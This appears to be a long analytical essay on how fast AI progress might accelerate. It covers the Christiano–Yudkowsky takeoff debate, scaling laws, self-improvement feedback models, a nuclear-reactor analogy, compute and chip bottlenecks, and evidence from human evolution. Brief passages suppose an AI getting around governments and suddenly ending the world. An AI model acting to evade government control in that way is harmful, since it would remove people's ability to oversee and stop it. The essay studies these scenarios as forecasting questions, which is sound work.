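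Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI improving AI, arguing that AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it. In the chat he also argued that when AI overtakes people as the main source of progress, it will be contributing about as much as they do, so the two together will be only about twice as fast as people alone. Suppose researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year, while AI contributes 0.1 in the first year and doubles its contribution each year. Total progress in each of the first five years is then 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6 units. AI overtakes people in the fifth year, when total progress is about 44% higher than the year before. For a sudden takeoff, AI would have to go almost directly from contributing very little to contributing far more than people.

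Christiano expected growth to explode once AI did about as much research as people. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again in perhaps six months, and again in three. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them together would take only two years. His essay therefore supports the steady-dial view only until AI reaches that level, and the tipping-point view afterward.

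### The output-doubling test

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, which also makes his prediction testable. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing at a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. He also expected an eight-year doubling (9 per cent a year) before a two-year doubling (41 per cent).

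A "slow" takeoff by this test could still be very abrupt. Suppose growth in five successive years is 3, 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent. Output grows by a factor of 1.03 × 1.10 × 1.30 × 1.50, or about 2.2, over the first four years, so the four-year doubling comes first, as Christiano predicts. Yet people would have only three unusual years before the year in which the economy doubled. If growth stayed at 3 per cent until the final year, output would rise by only 13 per cent over the first four years, and the takeoff would count as fast.

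Christiano was far from certain he was right. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Elsewhere he gave perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's gradual version a 69 per cent chance, which is close to his own estimate.

Yudkowsky was happy to predict the opposite, provided that an AI taking apart the solar system in a few days counted as a year in which output doubled. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died, rather than growth rising to 30 per cent and then 3,000 per cent. So only Christiano could win the argument while people were still alive to see it.

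### Scaling laws

Machine-learning researchers have found that a language model's error falls steadily as developers use more computation to train it. The model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average error is known as loss. In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that when developers divide the computation well between a larger model and more text, the loss *L* is proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training.

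If developers use ten times as much computation, the error falls by 11 per cent, because it is multiplied by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89. Using a hundred times as much reduces it by 21 per cent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

The error is an average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. An error of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent. With ten times the computation, the error falls to 2.67 and the typical probability rises to about 7 per cent.

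These gains are small for the computing power they require, but they are regular. Some of the trends that Kaplan and colleagues measured held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and changing the model's depth or width made little difference within a wide range. If computing power grows tenfold every few years, the error falls by the same percentage each time. If computing power stops growing, the error stops falling unless researchers find better methods. The formula cannot hold forever, because it would eventually bring the error close to zero, and nobody can predict human writing perfectly. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version in which the error never falls below a fixed minimum.

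A scaling law predicts a model's average error, not when the model will be able to do any particular thing, so an ability could appear suddenly even while the error falls smoothly. One of Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could tell from the trend what the models would be able to do. Nothing about a score of 0.80, he wrote, makes it obvious that such a model will be useful when one that scores 0.90 is largely useless. Astral Codex Ten could extend the line to guess that AI would reach 0.62 in about 2027, but nobody knew what score an AI would need to invent a superweapon.

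Gwern also objected to treating the trend as if it continued by itself. Each method improves quickly for a while and then levels off, so the overall line keeps rising only if someone finds another method in time. In Go, the search methods that programs relied on before AlphaGo had stopped improving much, and in 2021 they still could not come close to human champions on their own. This is a good reason to count researchers' ideas as part of the effort that drives progress. It is a weaker objection to the claim that progress is smooth, since many separate discoveries can still add up to a smooth line.

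In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether transformers, the design behind modern language models, had caused a jump in the scaling graphs. Christiano thought they had not. He said transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models bigger. Yudkowsky replied that the technology he feared might not produce a jump on existing tasks either. He said it could begin by improving much faster on some task few people were watching, and a graph of text prediction would not show it.

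### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because its effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt it. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and then firms and laws have to change around it. Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only the beginning of this process.

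Electricity is one of their main examples. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories and retrained their workers. AI faces further delays where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even where nothing prevents people from using AI, they may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

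They clarified their argument in a September 2025 guide, stressing that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it rather than when laboratories develop it. Later that year, in a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, they agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years. They do not expect one that soon, but this concession makes their forecast depend on how fast capability rises as well as on how fast people adopt it.

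Christiano expects slow adoption to limit AI's impact for a while. In "Takeoff Speeds" he wrote that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. He still expects explosive growth eventually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect either of the doublings in his test any time soon. They think customers, workplaces and laws cause the delays, which would therefore remain even if AI became much more capable.

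The two views differ on how much of the economy has to adopt AI before growth can take off. In 2021 Christiano pointed out that Google alone made up about 1 per cent of the American economy, and he imagined that Google and its peers might reach 10 to 20 per cent without many people having to change how they worked. Those companies could use AI to design better chips and better AI, and spend the proceeds on more data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals and schools but weaker for an AI laboratory, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready.

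### Would the smoothness show only in hindsight?

Yudkowsky's main complaint about "Takeoff Speeds" was that a slightly worse AI might come first and still have very little effect. Looking back, people can always find something similar that came just before an important invention. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95 per cent of the same ideas and handled 10 per cent as many transactions.

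Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a minor journal. The AI transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. Anyone who plots the right quantity afterwards will see that the AI improved at the same rate throughout, but nobody knew what to plot at the time.

Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual change in the money AI earns, the jobs it does and its results on any test already in use, so he was not relying on a quantity discovered later. If these were the wrong things to measure, he wanted Yudkowsky to suggest something better. He also thought that if an AI able to end the world could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too.

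This is a good reply to the charge that gradualists choose their graphs after the fact. It does not fully answer the IQ example, in which the AI's earnings might also stay close to zero until the last year or two. To answer it fully, Christiano needs the second step of his basic argument, that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He and Yudkowsky never agreed on how often that is true.

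Yudkowsky also thought feedback loops fit Christiano's argument poorly, and returned to his nuclear reactor example. If each neutron leads to 0.999 more, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.001 more, it has grown about 22,000-fold. Astral Codex Ten doubts that AI research has a threshold like this. Discoveries aren't constantly lost the way neutrons are, so an AI that can improve itself at all is already above the threshold, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. In Christiano's view, the loop is already running, since people have long used computers to build better computers, and better AI would speed it up.

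### Could regulation keep AI out of the output figures?

Yudkowsky had a second reason not to expect any warning in the output figures. Even in 2021, he said, scientists could design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely help. Similarly, a company might develop an AI that drives perfectly, and the world might end several years before regulators let anyone buy the car. He argued that only an AI powerful enough to get around governments would have a large effect, which would come all at once.

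Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions will keep AI from changing the economy quickly, even as AI improves. Yudkowsky expects this to last only until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

Christiano thought there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment, computer chips and the like. Some governments might not let people build them, but he thought it unlikely that every government would refuse. He also believed AI companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by taking over work that technology companies already paid for.

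If regulation can keep even very capable AI from raising measured output, then ordinary growth is not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view. But the regulation argument is much weaker in industries that do not require a licence, so programming is a fairer test of the two views than medicine or housing. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant. Christiano guessed that Codex would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year in value and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt forward within two.

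### How much does competition remove?

Yudkowsky compared the world of "Takeoff Speeds" to one without secrets, the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could find out but few know. In such a world, everyone can see which research will lead to powerful AI, and many companies are already paying for it. Yudkowsky thought that real inventions more often came from areas that had received little investment. People had spent huge sums on transport before the Wright brothers flew, but hardly any of it on aeroplanes. Likewise, a trillion dollars could go into AI while the decisive prototype came from research slightly different from the kind receiving most of the money.

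Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was an example of this. Companies were spending billions on software, but no other team of fifteen people with Google's computers was building a program like it. Christiano drew the opposite lesson. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs before AlphaGo, and when a large laboratory took over, the programs improved suddenly by what he thought was a few years of progress. He argued that nobody could repeat this in an industry that had already spent trillions on research. He admitted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people had spent only $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people avoided using AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

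They also discussed Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers used. Christiano believed that Nvidia was selling them for about ten times what they cost, and Yudkowsky remarked that this did not sound like the competitive world Christiano described. Christiano predicted that rivals would reduce the markup and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became, for a time, the most valuable company in the world. A lead in selling chips is different from a lead in AI capability, but the case suggests that a company can stay ahead for years even when its rivals have a strong incentive to catch up.

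Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a forecast they disagreed about, because both expected fairly ordinary progress until shortly before AI transformed the world. A few months later they settled on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought a little more likely than Christiano did. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores. This slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, but an early result is better evidence that progress is fast than that it comes in jumps.

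## The case for steady progress that becomes self-sustaining

Christiano's forecast of gradual progress followed by explosive growth requires AI's own work to eventually be enough to keep progress going, but it does not depend on there being a missing component.

### Good's argument

In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He wanted this to happen, and opened the essay by claiming that human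 survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

Good's argument doesn't depend on whether people build the first ultraintelligent machine through one great discovery or a long series of small improvements. But it is missing a step. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better again, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, yet the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent.

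In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue against Good that an explosion may not follow even if AI does all AI research, because ideas may become harder to find or the process may run short of something it needs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who think such limits will prevent an explosion. Defenders of the tipping-point view therefore need to explain when improvements lead to enough further improvements to sustain progress, and they have often borrowed an explanation from nuclear physics.

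### The Chicago reactor

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already compared minds with nuclear reactors, then called atomic piles. He wrote that an idea put into most minds produces less than one idea in reply, so the effect dies away, but that in a small number of minds one idea leads to a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that responds to ideas as those few minds do, though he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

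When a uranium atom splits in a reactor, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction cannot sustain itself, but it can amplify neutrons from another source. *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives the example of a reactor with *k* = 0.6 that receives 100 new neutrons in every generation. Each batch of 100 leads to 60 more in the next generation, then 36, then 22, and the total settles at 250 neutrons per generation.

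The amplification is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 for *k* = 0.9 and 100 for *k* = 0.99, so small increases in *k* matter more as *k* approaches 1. When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows without any outside source.

In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each night they left a metal foil near the centre, and in the morning measured how radioactive it had become. The reading was 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54 (Fermi, 1952, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*). The last layers contained nothing special, and the builders had put their best materials near the middle.

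The team also plotted a quantity that fell towards zero as the counts rose, and used it to predict that the reaction would become self-sustaining at about layer 56. Their earlier estimates had been less accurate. The United States Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that the reaction became self-sustaining when the pile was three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimate.

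On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, the team slowly withdrew the last of the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips. The reading rose after each early withdrawal and levelled off where Fermi had predicted, as Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes, but it kept rising after the final one.

With every strip out, *k* was about 1.0006, and Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly every minute. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* gives a doubling time of two minutes for the first run. The longer figure may come from the "relaxation time" of about two minutes that Fermi also reported. That term usually means the time a reaction takes to grow about 2.7-fold.

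The rise was this slow because some neutrons appear late. About 0.65 per cent of those from uranium-235 come from fragments that take between a fraction of a second and about a minute to decay. Since *k* was only 0.06 per cent above 1, the reaction needed these late neutrons to grow and could grow only as quickly as they appeared. A formula in the DOE handbook gives a doubling time of 68 seconds for these values, close to Fermi's figure. If *k* had been more than 0.65 per cent above 1, the reaction could have grown on immediate neutrons alone. According to the handbook, power could then rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second.

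A reaction can therefore become self-sustaining without becoming fast. The value of *k* determines whether it grows by itself, and as long as *k* stays close to 1, the delays determine how quickly it grows.

AI development has delays too. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, puts the training time for a leading model at about three months. But better AI might find ways to train models faster, while the chain reaction in the Chicago reactor could not make its late neutrons arrive sooner.

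The analogy to AI research also fails in other ways. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that one atom splits much like another, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Researchers must find a new improvement each time, and it may be harder or easier to find than the last, so AI research has no fixed *k*. Fermi's team could also estimate *k* in advance by testing samples of their materials, whereas AI developers have no comparable way to test a feedback loop before they run it.

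### A model of software that improves itself

Economists use a model that accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In this model, *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and *R* is the research effort to improve it. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues adapt from the economist Charles Jones, the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *R* to the power *λ*, divided by *A* to the power *β*.

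The first exponent, *λ*, measures how much extra research effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort brings only about 1.4 times the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The second exponent, *β*, measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose *β* is 1 and a team is improving its software by 2 per cent a month. Once the software is twice as good, the same team will improve it by only 1 per cent a month.

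Dividing *λ* by *β* gives *r*, the returns to research. If research effort keeps growing, software doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* to the power (*λ* − *β*). If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer.

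With *β* = 1, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last when *r* is 1.2, and 15 per cent more when *r* is 0.8. Taking the first doubling as the unit of time, the totals are:

| Doublings completed | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 7.7 | 40 | 1,715 |

The three cases look much the same at first. If the first doubling takes six months, the accelerating case finishes its second doubling 24 days before the steady case, and the slowing case finishes 27 days after the steady case. Few measures of AI progress are precise enough to show such a difference. By the tenth doubling, the accelerating case has taken less than three years and the slowing case about ten.

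Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for the *r* of AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so nobody can yet tell which column is closest to the truth.

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the model predicts infinitely good software after about 7.7 units of time. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the model must stop being accurate before then. Forethought suggests AI progress could become at most about 100 times as fast as it has been recently.

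Even the slowing case counts as self-sustaining growth, though not by Tadepalli's stricter standard, which requires progress to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues also require acceleration and describe growth below that threshold as "fizzling out". But at *r* = 0.8, the software still becomes a thousand times better before the tenth doubling is over.

Ordinary progress could make a feedback loop self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into links, measure the strength of each link, and multiply the strengths together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in AI capability speeds up software improvement by 0.6 per cent. The strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Better software may also help directly, by giving researchers more to build on. If this adds 0.6, the total is 0.9, and growth slows because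 that is below 1.

Then AI gradually becomes more useful to researchers, and the second link strengthens from 0.6 to 0.9. The total passes 1 when the link reaches 0.8, then rises to 1.05, and growth begins to accelerate. Nobody adds anything new as the total passes 1, and progress is hardly faster just after that point than just before. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how, on the tipping-point view, growth can accelerate without anyone adding a missing component.

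### Must a feedback loop fizzle or explode?

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a system that improves itself should either fizzle quickly or explode. Technology had improved roughly exponentially with human researchers, and he thought it would be odd if the same curve continued once the researchers were improving too. A gradual takeoff would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he saw no reason to expect that rate.

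He was right that *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1, but a change can be gradual by human standards if *r* is close enough to 1. How close it needs to be depends on how far the software can improve.

Suppose we call a change gradual if it takes between half and twice as long as it would if every doubling took the same time. For ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, the change is gradual for any *r* from about 0.8 to 1.27. If the first doubling took six months, the whole improvement would take between two and a half and ten years. For forty doublings, a trillionfold improvement, *r* would have to be between about 0.95 and 1.06. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore weak for a loop that soon reaches its limits and much stronger for one that can run for a long time.

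These calculations assume that *r* never changes. Cunningham and colleagues think it probably would, since a loop can use up the easy improvements or run short of something it needs. Progress might accelerate for several doublings and then slow down.

The claim also applies only to a closed loop, and AI research is not closed while companies keep buying computers. Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the computing power available for running AI researchers doubles every year. Without a feedback loop, the added computing power would double the software 0.8 times a year. But if the improved software also supplies more researchers, they add another 0.64 doublings, which lead to 0.51 more, and so on. In the long run, the software doubles four times a year, five times the rate without a loop.

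That multiplier is 1/(1 − *r*), the same formula as for a reactor below the critical point. At *r* = 0.9 it is 10. A loop too weak to accelerate by itself can therefore make AI progress much faster as long as people keep adding computing power. If they stopped, the growth rate would begin to fall. An observer who saw only the rapid progress might wrongly conclude that AI had passed the tipping point.

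Yudkowsky's argument is strongest once AI has taken over the research, outside inputs have stopped growing, and much improvement is still possible. It gives little reason to expect progress to either fizzle out or explode, with nothing in between, while people still play a large part in the research.

### Scarce computing power

The model above includes only researchers, but AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers and no more computers than before, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to test their ideas.

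How serious this would be depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory starts with 1 unit of research labour and 1 unit of computing power for experiments, and makes 1 unit of progress a month. If progress is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, ten times the labour raises progress to only about 1.8 units a month, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. If progress is instead the square root of their product, 100 times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, and adding labour can raise it without limit.

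Economists call two inputs gross complements when extra amounts of one are worth little without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, say that sceptics of a software-only explosion rely on the assumption that labour and computing power are gross complements. If they are, the loop dies out however many AI researchers there are.

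Sceptics argue that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of computing power. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and even a brilliant researcher may be unable to predict which methods will fail. But better researchers can choose more informative experiments and notice mistakes before wasting a month of computer time on them. More efficient software also allows more experiments on the same machines. These are good reasons to think that extra labour can substitute for some computing power, but they do not show that it could keep doing so through a thousandfold increase in labour.

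Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers might also run short of good data, or of computing power for training the next model and running AI researchers. Even a laboratory with plenty of chips could run short of computing power, because training, experiments and the AIs that plan the experiments all have to share those chips.

### Tasks that resist automation

The other main brake is work that AI cannot speed up. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, with 90 spent on reading, programming and analysis, and ten on a task that AI cannot do, such as judging which results are worth pursuing. If AI does the 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is only about five times as fast overall. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. However fast AI becomes, the project still takes at least ten days, so it can never go more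 than ten times as fast.

This ceiling applies whatever the value of *r*. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, the slow tenth takes up nearly all the time, so further improvements in AI hardly help, and the loop continues but can no longer accelerate.

A tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one, so the brake can prevent an explosion in the mathematical sense without making the change slow by ordinary standards.

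The limit also rises if the slow part shrinks. If AI later learns to do nine of those ten days' work almost instantly, the limit goes from ten times to 100 times the original speed. Christiano expected the human share of research to keep shrinking in this way. It matters whether AI learns to do the last tasks gradually or remains unable to do them for years while it does everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a version of the problem in which AI improves at some kinds of research but not others. AI might become very good at making existing programs run faster, because a computer can check each attempt within seconds, but remain poor at devising new training methods. The loop would then accelerate until those speedups ran out. Or AI might improve at everything AI research requires but make little difference elsewhere in the economy. AI would then reach the tipping point, but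 few people outside the laboratories would notice.

### Loops that run through chips and factories

A shortage of computing power would stop the software loop only until someone built more computers. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI raises economic output, which pays for more computers. AI could also help more directly, by designing chips or running the factories that make them. Forethought therefore distinguishes three feedback loops: software, chip technology and chip production.

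| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI developers | Months, to train new models | About 50 per cent | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers | Many months, to produce the new chips | About 65 per cent | About a millionfold |
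| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years, to build factories | About 80 per cent | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can collect the data they need by watching their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their apprentices and many of the experiments are physical. Chip production needs robots that can do everything from mining raw materials to operating a factory, and robotics has advanced slowly.

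Forethought sees three ways an intelligence explosion could happen if AI automates each loop while the earlier ones are still running. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An "AI-technology" explosion needs the first two, and Forethought gives about a 75 per cent chance that together they are strong enough for progress to accelerate. A "full-stack" explosion needs all three, and the chance that these are strong enough is about 90 per cent. Forethought calls these figures very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

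The loop with the longest delay is also the one most likely to accelerate. If twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, output keeps doubling even if nobody improves the designs. In the model above, this means *r* is already 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Scarce materials could pull it back down, though Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The argument is strong once robots can do all the work, but it doesn't show when they will be able to.

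Software has the shortest delays, and Forethought thinks it has a lot of room to improve. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will use about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations in training, while a person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would then be a 100,000-fold improvement. Forethought guesses that software could become another ten million times more efficient before reaching physical limits, for a total gain of a trillionfold. The ten-million-fold figure is very uncertain because it depends on how far the human brain is from the best possible learner.

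The three explosions would also involve different companies and countries. A single American company might begin a software explosion with its own staff and the computers it already had. An explosion that included better chips would also involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion might depend heavily on countries with a large industrial base, such as China.

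There may therefore be more than one tipping point. In one scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible, a software explosion makes AI about a thousand times more efficient and then slows down. Explosions based on chips and factories come later and start slowly. During the lull, people might reasonably conclude that the feedback loop had failed and progress depended on human effort again, while AI was learning to design chips and run the factories that make them.

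## What human evolution and past inventions show about sudden change

Nobody has lived through an AI transition, so people on every side of the argument look for precedents. They most often turn to the evolution of humans from apes, and they also argue about inventions, especially the atomic bomb, the aeroplane and Bitcoin.

### From apes to humans

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and the two species shared a common ancestor fairly recently in evolutionary terms. Yet humans build nuclear power stations, while chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Yudkowsky infers that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a small change to a mind just below it can enormously increase what that mind can do. If so, AI may have a similar threshold.

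The usual figures for human brain evolution are roughly right. Astral Codex Ten says humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor about seven million years ago and that the number of neurons has quadrupled since. Biologists mostly date the split to between six and eight million years ago, though some estimates are older. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's has an estimated 28 billion. If the common ancestor had a brain like a chimpanzee's, the increase is closer to threefold. Brain volume has also roughly tripled, from about 400 cubic centimetres to about 1,350.

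Brain size alone can't explain the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees. A rhesus monkey has about 6 billion neurons, so the step from monkey to chimpanzee was proportionally larger than the step from chimpanzee to human, but it led to nothing remarkable.

Seven million years is also a small part of the history of animal brains. Astral Codex Ten starts that history 500 million years ago and the history of AI in 1955. On that scale, seven million years of evolution corresponds to about one year of AI research, so AI would take only about a year to go from chimpanzee level to human level. The post rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing links the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research.

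The third fact is less simple than it looks. Most of the difference in power came long after the difference in brains. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for more than 95 per cent of that time. People 50,000 years ago had modern brains but no cities, metal or writing. The gap also looks wider than it was because the species in between have died out. *Homo erectus*, with a brain roughly two thirds the size of ours, made stone tools and spread across much of Africa and Asia for well over a million years.

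In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used the first two facts to argue against a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. He reasoned that if the brains are so similar and the time was so short, humans probably did not acquire a fundamentally new way of thinking. Yudkowsky can reply that a small change to an old way of thinking was enough. The facts about brains fit both positions, which differ on what the small change did.

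### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano replies that natural selection was not selecting for the abilities that make humans powerful. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so its ancestors could have gone millions of years without a simple change that would have made them much better at it. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, who hardly benefit from passing knowledge to the next generation, even if their group benefits a great deal. These abilities improved quickly once circumstances changed and natural selection began to favor them. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning and will not leave a simple, valuable change unmade for long.

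Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs great products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it hires salespeople, sales suddenly jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that has always cared about sales shouldn't expect the same jump.

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are useless at engineering because their intelligence is not general. Building a nuclear plant takes knowledge of fields such as physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Natural selection could never have trained an animal in each of these separately, but brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to work for all of them. In his exchange with Christiano, he concluded that there are "ways to eat whole swaths of domains at once", and that AI researchers could find one whether or not evolution had selected for it.

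He granted that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. He also thought the AI of 2021 was general but shallow, because training on huge amounts of data had given it wide coverage without the depth of even a chimpanzee's mind. But he accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by showing that AI might not follow the human pattern and then assuming smooth progress by default.

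The accusation is partly fair, because Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump without supplying any evidence of smoothness. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early response to him, argues that if evolution produced a rapid change despite proceeding in small steps, the space of possible minds probably has some steep regions, where small changes in design greatly increase ability. Researchers can take larger steps, so they might cross such a region even faster. A commenter replied that evolution may have begun to favour general intelligence only very late, and then improved it quickly but continuously. If so, human evolution provides almost no evidence about AI. The post itself claims only "small but positive evidence" for sudden change.

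### Ngo's objections

Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture, the ability to absorb and build on what others know, because a primitive form of culture is easier to imagine than a primitive form of science. Christiano's reply holds only if simple changes were available that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, and if AI developers keep pursuing every simple change that would make AI much more powerful. Ngo gave the first condition about a 50 per cent chance and the second about 30 per cent. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is about 15 per cent.

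Ngo considered three reasons why chimpanzees never developed much culture. The first, which Christiano's reply requires, is that natural selection may not have rewarded culture directly. Ngo gave this a 45 per cent chance. Selection might not reward language, for example, because it is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and speakers may lie. But many animals have evolved ways to cooperate despite similar problems, often by starting with relatives. Ngo gave a 40 per cent chance that culture is of little use to an animal until its other mental skills are close to human, and a 15 per cent chance that an animal without such skills could not acquire culture at all.

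In either of those last two cases, the suddenness came from how abilities depend on one another, not from evolution failing to select for usefulness. AI could therefore show the same pattern even if developers aimed for usefulness throughout. In the comments on his post, Ngo asked whether evolution took an odd path through the possible minds or whether usefulness itself rises in jumps. Nobody has a good way to answer that from the single example of human evolution.

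Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons* (1969). Ngo suspected that nobody studying chimpanzees would have predicted the value of culture without having seen it. Developers also leave the details of a neural network to an automatic training process they understand poorly. They may train it on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other abilities follow, as happened with GPT-3. In that case they are, like evolution, selecting for something other than usefulness.

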